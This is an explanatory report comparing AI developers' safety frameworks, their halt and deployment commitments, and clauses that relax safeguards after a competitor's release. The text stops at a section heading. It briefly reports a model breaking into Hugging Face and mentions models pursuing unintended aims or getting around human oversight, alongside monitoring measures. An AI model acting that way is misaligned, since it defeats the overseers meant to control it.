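# Promises by AI developers to halt training or release, and the exceptions tied to competitors

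## Safety frameworks and the promise to stop

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks, limiting those risks, and deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The idea came from METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023.

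These documents cover a short list of dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sees agreement forming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and on models that act autonomously or automate AI research. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as examples of harms that get less attention.

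Many frameworks also contain a halt commitment, a statement that the company will stop training, development or release under stated conditions. This is probably the hardest promise in a framework to keep, because a company that stops loses time while its rivals keep working.

### How an if-then commitment works

Commitments to halt are usually conditional. The company defines a dangerous level of ability, called a capability threshold, and tests each new model for it. If the tests find that a model has reached the threshold, the company can continue only with a stated set of safeguards in place. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer would respond by adding stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

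Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, gives an example of the "if". One of its thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. No single test settles whether a model can do that, so someone has to decide based on the results of several. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, METR reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials (which measure how much access to the model helps a novice), tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public set of biology questions.

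According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically apply two thresholds in sequence. If a model crosses the first, the capability threshold, the company then assesses whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or train it further. A halt therefore requires both a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards. The Forum defends this arrangement because it keeps companies from building safeguards years before they need them or starting too late.

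Both findings are hard to pin down. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put extra protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon, according to an update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The three companies treated an unclear result as if it were positive, which counts in favour of the method, but they responded by adding safeguards rather than halting.

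In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They found that none of the companies had published a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's refusals. Without one, outsiders who want to know whether a company's promise requires it to halt have to take the company's word that its safeguards are good enough.

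### The promise made in Seoul

The most widely shared halt commitment is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and Minimax joined later. Stelling and colleagues note that two large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed.

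AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In paragraph IV, signatories commit to processes under which they would further develop and deploy a model only if they assess that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds. They also commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

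This promise is strong on its face because it covers development as well as release and does not use the word "may". But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its model stays below them. A developer that sets its threshold high enough can keep the promise without ever stopping. As a partial check, the text requires companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

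The commitments have no legal force of their own. Their text describes them as voluntary and provides for no inspector or penalty. In the UK government's press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulation would have to accompany it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that the responsible British ministry, when asked about mandatory commitments, answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". The same article notes that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, to let government testers examine models before release, and that Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. California and the European Union have since attached some legal duties to published frameworks.

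The Seoul text seems to have worked at least in getting companies to publish frameworks. In the 2024 edition of its survey, METR found three detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, just after the deadline, it counted twelve. The new ones were from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

Other totals for 2025 differ a little. The Frontier Model Forum counts "more than a dozen" firms, and some counts for the end of the year reach thirteen. Most of the difference probably depends on what counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* leaves out IBM, which has summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, whose published framework concerns AI that runs on the device itself. Including either company gives a total of thirteen. Counting documents instead of companies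 also gives thirteen, because Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. Drafts also complicate the count. METR was already counting xAI in March 2025, though xAI did not release its final version until August. The latest total, from Bengio and colleagues in February 2026, is again twelve. Six signatories had published nothing that METR would count or treat as a borderline case: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

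### Which activity stops

A promise to pause can mean different things, because a company can stop at any stage of a model's development or use. The first stage is pre-training, a long and expensive run in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks and teaches it, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. Internal use begins when the company's own staff and software start working with the model, often well before anyone outside hears of it. Public release makes the model available outside the company, either as a service or as a file that anyone can download.

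A development halt covers further training and other work that makes a model more capable, while a deployment hold covers only the model's use, whether outside the company or inside it. How much each protects depends on the danger. Withholding public release removes most of the risk that a stranger will get a chatbot's help with a pathogen. A deployment hold does little to prevent theft, because the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) remain on the company's servers. A hold that covers only public release also leaves engineers free to use the model to build its successor, which is an important gap when automated AI research is one of the listed dangers.

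Promises to halt training have gaps too. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training. A company whose promise covered only new pre-training runs could keep making its existing model more capable for months.

METR's December 2025 survey found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. These counts don't measure how firm the conditions are, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

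### Risk compared with what

A threshold also needs a measure of risk, which can be absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is the total risk that a model poses. Marginal risk is the risk that it adds to a baseline the company chooses, such as a world without AI, the models of 2023, or a rival's current model.

Suppose that 100 people could build a certain weapon without AI. A rival's model, already on sale, raises that number to 980, and a company's new model would raise it to 1,000. The absolute measure is the total of 1,000 people who could then build the weapon. The new model's marginal contribution is 900 people when compared with a world without AI, and 20 when compared with the rival's model.

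All three figures describe the same model on the same day. A company that has promised to stop when its model "significantly increases" the danger would have to stop if it measured against a world without AI, but could continue if it measured against the rival. If the baseline moves, each release by another company reduces the marginal risk of the next one, so the same model can look safer after a competitor's release. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, prevents this. If the clause names no baseline, the company can choose one after seeing the test results.

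### Reading a halt clause

How much a halt clause demands depends on six parts. The trigger is the event that activates the clause. The activity halted is one or more of the stages from pre-training to public release. The verb determines how firm the promise is, from "will" to "may" to the still weaker "may consider". The release condition is what must be true before work resumes. The fifth part is the person who decides, and the sixth is the exceptions. These include competitor exceptions, which let a company lower its own requirements because a rival has developed or released a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

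The published frameworks are weak on several of these. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that readers often cannot tell who has the final decision or a veto. No framework scored above 50% for having a clear policy of putting development on hold when safeguards fall short, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies have written down, so a developer that is strict in practice but documents little would score badly. The study also graded an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five large developers with fuller frameworks but still finds "weak teeth", including a lack, in some cases, of clear decision authority.

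Two invented clauses show the range. The first is firm:

> If any test in Annex A shows that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, we will stop all training and all use of that model, inside and outside the company, on the same day. Work will resume only when an outside auditor confirms in writing that our safeguards meet the standard in Annex B. The chief safety officer orders the halt, and nobody in the company may overrule that order. This clause has no exceptions.

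The second is weak:

> Where we conclude that a model presents unacceptable risk, we may consider delaying its release until we are comfortable with the mitigations in place, taking into account the availability of comparable models.

| Part | Firm clause | Weak clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A result on a published test | The company's own conclusion |
| Activity halted | All training and all use | Release only |
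| Verb | "will stop" | "may consider delaying" |
| Release condition | An outside auditor's written confirmation | The company's comfort |
| Person who decides | The chief safety officer | Nobody named |
| Exceptions | None | Comparable models elsewhere |

One soft part of a promise can undo five hard ones. The verb is the easiest part to notice and, for that reason, perhaps the least informative. If the second clause said "will stop", it would still require almost nothing, because the company need never reach the conclusion that triggers it. If the first clause included the words about comparable models, a rival's careless release could free the company from the whole commitment.

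Firm wording also does not settle whether the company can get out of the clause. A commitment is binding if leaving it would both breach the company's own text or a law and bring an outside penalty, such as a fine. It is escapable if the company's own text lets it leave through discretion, an exception or an amendment. A commitment is neither if its text allows no way out but the company could break it, for example by continuing to train, without an outside penalty.

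A company can escape the weak clause by relying on its verb, on the company's own judgement of the risk, or on the reference to other models. The firm clause has none of these exits, but it may be just as easy to escape, because a company that keeps the right to amend its framework could delete the clause and resume training the next day. METR found provisions for updating the policy in all twelve frameworks, and its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

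There are decent reasons for keeping this discretion. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be informative three years later, and a company that could never correct a badly drawn threshold might have to halt over a harmless model or proceed with a dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. They object that some companies have weakened their commitments without publishing a reason, so outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a retreat. The signatories of the Seoul text foresaw this problem and, according to the AGORA copy, reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" but promised to make the changes public and give their reasons. By the definitions above, the Seoul promise is escapable, provided the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them.

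## What each developer promises to stop, and when

Every company with a safety framework writes its own halt clause, regardless of what it signed in Seoul, and the clauses differ considerably. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 that month. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, but version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be the latest. For Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller developers, the wording here comes from the frameworks METR compared in December 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, so it is a separate case.

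### Development halts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the bluntest rule. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of three areas (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A Critical model opens a new route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent. A model at the lower threshold, High, makes an existing route significantly easier. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

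OpenAI's Critical thresholds are high. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat once someone connects it to the right equipment. For self-improvement, OpenAI gives an early sign and a late one. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months, so the acceleration OpenAI fears would be months old before this sign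 was met.

Read literally, the word "specified" lets OpenAI resume once it has written down what adequate safeguards would be. The framework closes most of this gap elsewhere by also requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development, so OpenAI has to both write the standard and meet it before resuming. But it would be writing that standard with a Critical model already on its servers and a strong commercial reason to resume. The framework's examples of safeguards are all for High models, and an independent commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, likewise notes that the responses to Critical thresholds are "not yet specified".

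OpenAI also leaves the scope of the halt unclear. "Further development" could mean work on the Critical model alone, or work on any model likely to be as capable. Under the first reading, the company could stop training one model and start training its successor.

A development halt also depends on someone noticing the danger during development. OpenAI runs its standard tests before deployment. It will examine a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, reviews the test scores and reaches what the framework calls a "holistic judgment", so the scores alone don't determine the outcome.

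In the summer of 2026 OpenAI interpreted this trigger cautiously. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The post also describes the safeguards that a Critical model needs, in areas such as robustness against cyber abuse, and alignment and monitoring. Publicly, at least, OpenAI was filling in the missing standard as it confirmed that a model had reached the threshold, although in 2025 it had said that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far.

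### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

OpenAI has described several new rules that it has not yet put into a new edition of its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it describes an emergency stop. Whenever a model can use tools, automated monitors now watch it during evaluations and during reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

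The emergency stop differs from the Critical rule in almost every part. It is triggered by a model's actions rather than its capabilities. It stops one activity, perhaps for an hour, and the staff on call decide when to use it. Unlike OpenAI's other halt rules, it has a deadline. OpenAI "expects" a pause but does not say that the teams must order one.

The monitoring requirement covers training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI therefore has to judge a model's ability before the rule applies to it, and it can judge wrongly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had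 underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. By November OpenAI also required a model to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. This is a useful check on release and use by staff, but it does much less to stop training, because a model that fails its review can stay in the research stage, where training takes place. In that stage, OpenAI relies on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), monitoring, and a policy of training frontier models without live internet access.

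### How Meta, Google and others halt development

Meta's rule for its most dangerous models used to be as direct as OpenAI's. In version 1.1 of its earlier framework, Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The matching sentence in the April 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, omits those words. Meta says there only that it will implement the measures in a table, and the table's heading for critical risk is "Develop with Mitigations".

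Meta's commitment has changed less in substance than the heading suggests. Meta will continue developing a critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". At that level, the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has described. Meta also concedes that the security a critical model needs, including tight limits on who can reach its weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Work on such a model would therefore probably have to stop for a time.

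The trigger has also become broader. Under the old framework Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is a demanding test, since a model rarely provides the only way to do something. Now it is enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. (The older test survives as a second trigger, for models whose deployment risk Meta cannot mitigate.)

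Despite these gains, the release condition in Meta's table is looser than the one in its text. The table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but does not define "acceptable". For critical models, Meta promises to prevent theft of the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such qualification to high-risk models, which are less dangerous. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that announced the framework, describes it as "more rigorous" and does not mention that it drops the promise to stop.

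Google DeepMind's development clause is weaker than either. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said that if existing safeguards might not be enough for a model, its response may include putting deployment or further development on hold. Because the clause uses "may", Google could keep training and still be following its framework. In its December 2025 survey, when version 3.0 was in force, METR still counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting development.

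In the wording that METR compared, Microsoft says it will pause both development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until its mitigation methods have caught up. The promise to pause is firm, but the trigger is soft because the clause applies only once Microsoft has concluded that its own safeguards are inadequate.

Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, set scores on public and private coding benchmarks as a warning line. If its models pass that line before the company has tests for dangerous capabilities, Magic promises to halt development until the tests are ready. This is one of the few triggers that outsiders could partly check, because scores on public benchmarks are hard to dispute. But the promise to halt applies only when the tests are missing. If Magic has the tests and they reveal a dangerous ability, pausing development is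 a last resort.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, promises to restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and to pause development if it cannot reach the required level of security. Pausing development makes sense in the second case because a thief can steal a model's weights even if the model has not been deployed. According to METR, NVIDIA has a condition for halting development but none for halting deployment.

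Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that is not among METR's twelve, published a framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For red-zone models, the framework calls for suspending development, deployment or both.

### Deployment holds

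Developers give up less by delaying a release than by stopping research, and their deployment clauses tend to be firmer. OpenAI's rules bar it from deploying High models until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, including how well each works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

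The group only advises; OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without them. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. This is a real check, though the board would usually be acting after the company's leaders had decided.

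OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, contains a second deployment rule. Under this rule, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. The rule covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in the older document. It also adds harmful manipulation as a risk category, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

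The newer document, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, is weaker on development, so the company's firmest promise to halt is still in the Preparedness Framework. The newer document's top tier for cyberattack ability repeats the framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but OpenAI attaches no halt to that tier. OpenAI writes that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". A reader can infer that OpenAI would refuse approval to a model with unacceptable risk, but the document contains no promise to stop. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its most serious risks.

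Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, its name for a capability threshold. A safety case is a written argument, open to assessment, that the company has reduced the model's severe risks to an acceptable level. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the developers prepare safeguards and the safety case, and a corporate governance body reviews the case. The model becomes generally available only if that body approves.

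This is stronger than a bare promise to be careful, because the people who want to release the model must first show that it is safe enough. The weak point is that a body inside Google decides whether they have done so. A commentary on the current text, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its tougher security standard, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. But it finds the new section on governance "thin" and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. "General availability" is also narrower than "deployment", so it could allow a limited trial before approval.

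Among the large developers, Meta has the clearest release condition for high-risk models. It will deploy such a model only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to the "moderate or lower" level. OpenAI, by comparison, has to decide what "sufficiently" means each time. Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level before safeguards, and deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director reports to the officer responsible for building the models, so the review is not independent.

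Amazon says it will not deploy a model that exceeds its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but it makes no such promise about training. Because the promise requires only "appropriate" safeguards, Amazon decides which ones are sufficient.

The remaining clauses are weaker. Naver, the South Korean internet company, withholds a high-risk general-purpose system until it has taken further safety measures, but it may open a high-risk system built for a special purpose to authorised users. xAI's August 2025 wording allows it to shut down a system temporarily if letting it run would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. That power would be useful in an emergency, but xAI does not commit to using it, and the clause deals mainly with systems already running. According to METR, Cohere has no condition for halting training or release.

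### Whether internal use counts

A deployment hold may allow a company's staff to use a model that the public cannot. OpenAI's limits on internal use depend on the type of risk. It requires strong security from the start for a model rated High in biology, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI gives no figure for "large-scale".

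For self-improvement, the High threshold triggers only security controls. This is odd because a model at that threshold would be as useful as a capable research engineer working for every OpenAI researcher, and the company would get that benefit by using the model internally. OpenAI describes the High stage as a time to invest in safety research and security before a model becomes Critical, but until then the rule doesn't stop staff from using the model to build its successor.

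OpenAI's later documents say more about internal use of models. The May 2026 governance framework applies to internal use "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. Under the November rules, a model needs a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

Google extended its reviews to internal use in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would require safety cases for large-scale internal deployments as well as external launches when a model reaches the advanced levels for machine-learning research, because such models can pose risks while still inside the company. The extension does not cover models that are dangerous only in biology or cyberattacks.

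Meta lists internal deployment among the kinds it plans for, so its rule for high-risk models seems to cover use by employees. It also promises to regularly assess the risk from internal use and to give authorities a summary "as appropriate".

### The clauses side by side

The table's entries for OpenAI come from the 2025 framework, and those for Google combine the 2025 versions. A dash means unknown.

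| Developer | Trigger | Activity halted | Verb | Release condition | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical or High capability | Development at Critical; deployment at High | halt; do not deploy | Critical: standard specified, then met. High: risk sufficiently minimised | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | General release; possibly development | only if approved; may, for development | Approved safety case | A corporate governance body |
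| Meta | Critical or high risk | Development at critical; deployment at high | proceed only if | Risk reduced to moderate or lower (the table also has "acceptable levels" for development) | Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | will pause | Mitigation catches up with the risk | Executive officers or their delegates |
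| G42 | Required safeguards out of reach | Development if security is lacking; deployment if misuse protection is lacking | must | Required level reached | Its Frontier AI Governance Board |
| Magic | Benchmark scores passed before danger tests exist | Development | will halt | Tests ready | — |
| NVIDIA | — | Development | — | — | — |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Model in the red zone | Development, deployment or both | suspend | — | — |
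| Amazon | Risk threshold exceeded | Deployment | will not deploy | Appropriate safeguards | — |
| Naver | High assessed risk | Deployment | withhold | Further safety measures | The board or its risk committee |
| xAI | A running system that raises the likelihood of catastrophe | Use of the system | may shut down | A more targeted response | — |
| Cohere | None | None | None | None | None |

No known release condition requires the consent of anyone outside the company. OpenAI may ask independent experts for evidence, and Meta consults them when it sees fit, but neither gives them a veto.

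The table also leaves out the clauses that let a company relax its requirements after a rival's release. OpenAI has one, so its commitment is less firm than it looks in the table.

### What has changed since the first versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking its safeguards into account. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below, and continue developing it only if it scored high or below. OpenAI repeated the development rule in a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris (OpenAI, 2025), two months before it changed the framework.

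OpenAI's 2025 rule has a stricter trigger for a halt than its 2023 rule. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could keep training a model with Critical ability in cyberattack if safeguards brought its score down to High. The ability itself now triggers a halt, even with those safeguards, at least until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI now tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to see what an attacker could extract from it. In its list of changes, the company calls the old practice of rerunning the ability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". That seems right, since a refusal may hide an ability without removing it.

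The release condition became looser in exchange. It used to require a score of high or below, but now requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk, which has no set grade. OpenAI decides case by case whether its safeguards meet that standard.

OpenAI also narrowed the list of dangers that can cause a halt. It dropped persuasion from the framework, saying that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that its other policies deal with it. It moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a list of subjects for research, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Its reasons for moving the nuclear risks include that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that weapons material is hard to obtain. For these risks it promises stronger safeguards and says that it will "consider further actions" in consultation with the US government.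 Under the 2025 text, extreme abilities in any one of these areas can no longer force a halt on their own.

Google has loosened its commitment on training and tightened its commitment on release. In the first version of its framework, which Google DeepMind dates to 17 May 2024, Google said that if a model reached its warning thresholds before safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise early-warning tests. The second option already allowed Google to keep training. In February 2025 Google changed "would" to "may", which weakened the commitment to pause development further.

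Over the same period, Google strengthened its promise about release while weakening the one about training. The February 2025 version required an approved safety case before general availability, and the September announcement extended the reviews to some internal use. OpenAI tightened its test for a halt but now applies it to fewer dangers.

### How outsiders score the promises

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure differences like these in their study for SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 marks, they published their reasoning, the passage they relied on and a suggested improvement.

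Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. To check whether the standard was too high, the researchers scored a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It got 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is in things that at least one competitor already does.

In the study's ideal halt clause, a company sets one measurable indicator that shows when a risk has risen too far and another that shows whether its safeguards are strong enough to match that risk. If the company cannot reach the required level of safeguards, it should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. No framework's policy on halting development scored above 50% against this standard.

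Weak definitions of risk tolerance, the most risk a company is prepared to accept, help to explain those marks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining theirs. A company that has not said how much risk is too much cannot write a precise trigger for a halt, however firmly it promises to stop.

The finding that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing fits Google's development clause and xAI's shutdown clause well, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic use firm verbs. These four companies keep their discretion through words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate", and through the right to judge whether those words apply, so searching the frameworks for "may" would miss most of the discretion.

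Stelling and colleagues also assessed who could resist commercial pressure inside each company. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. These scores matter for halts because the person who orders one will be delaying the company's most valuable project.

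The researchers acknowledge that they relied on judgement and scored only written policies. The scores also measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could raise its score by adding a well-drafted paragraph that it never expects to use.

METR's tally of halt conditions avoids disputes about whether a clause deserves 25% or 50%, but it puts Microsoft's "will pause" and Google's "may" in the same column. Neither survey covers the texts of 2026. Grades also depend on what the grader looks for. Meta's new clause would rate below version 1.1 as a promise to stop, but probably above it for stating the level of risk that the safeguards must achieve.

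## Clauses that relax safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI promises to hold back dangerous models, but the "Marginal risk" section it added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 makes an exception. If another developer builds or releases a dangerous system with weaker protection, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards, subject to several conditions. Anthropic wrote its first exception for a rival's conduct in 2023, and Google adopted related wording in February 2025.

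Developers include these clauses because safeguards take time and money, and strict safeguards on one model may do little good if a similar model elsewhere has hardly any. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a developer holding itself to a fixed standard could handicap its own work if others proceed with a lower one. Whether matching a careless rival leaves the total risk unchanged is disputed. The clauses also differ widely in what they allow and what they require in return.

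### What sets off OpenAI's clause

The clause applies when a rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in one of OpenAI's three risk areas, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI has not defined "comparable". In its list of changes, it describes the rival's system as one "we would assess" as High or Critical, so it applies its own thresholds regardless of the rival's assessment.

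The words "develop or release" make the framework's trigger broader than OpenAI's public summary suggested. OpenAI's post announcing the new text, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a model the rival has developed and not released. Outsiders can rarely test an unreleased model, so OpenAI would have much less evidence about it than about a released one.

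Before it changes anything, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this. It has published no method or minimum standard of evidence for doing so, and no outside reviewer has to agree. The framework comes closest to describing the evidence in its general rules on safeguards, under which the Safety Advisory Group looks at other companies' deployed models and "any public evidence of the safeguards applied".

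The confirmation could be hard to make. OpenAI tests its own models in versions that almost never refuse a request, but it has no such version of a competitor's closed model. If the competitor's chatbot answers dangerous questions freely, a single test would reveal both the ability and the weak safeguards. If the chatbot refuses, OpenAI can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or its refusals are hiding it.

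The rival's other safeguards are even harder to see. OpenAI's framework describes three kinds of protection against malicious users: refusals that withstand attacks, monitoring that catches misuse, and limits on who gets access. An outsider can attack the refusals and open accounts to see whether the company closes them. But these tests would reveal little about how many people review flagged conversations or how well the company protects its model's weights.

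*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, points out that companies may keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, so a rival's model can look less protected than it is. Public claims can also exaggerate what the model can do. Either mistake would make a company more likely to lower its own safeguards. Even a developer's own model can be hard to assess. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold for them.

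The clause would probably be easiest to use after a rival published a model's weights. OpenAI could then run the model on its own computers, train it to stop refusing requests, and test it much as it tests its own models. The rival would have no reliable way to monitor people who had downloaded the weights. For closed models, companies would need to cooperate. Williams and colleagues note that they have occasionally done so by testing one another's systems.

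The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay published on 30 November 2026, said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If so, it could seldom meet a serious standard of "rigorous" confirmation for a closed model. OpenAI also proposed shared standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. These would address the concern behind the clause by raising the rival's safeguards instead of lowering OpenAI's.

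### What OpenAI may change, and on what conditions

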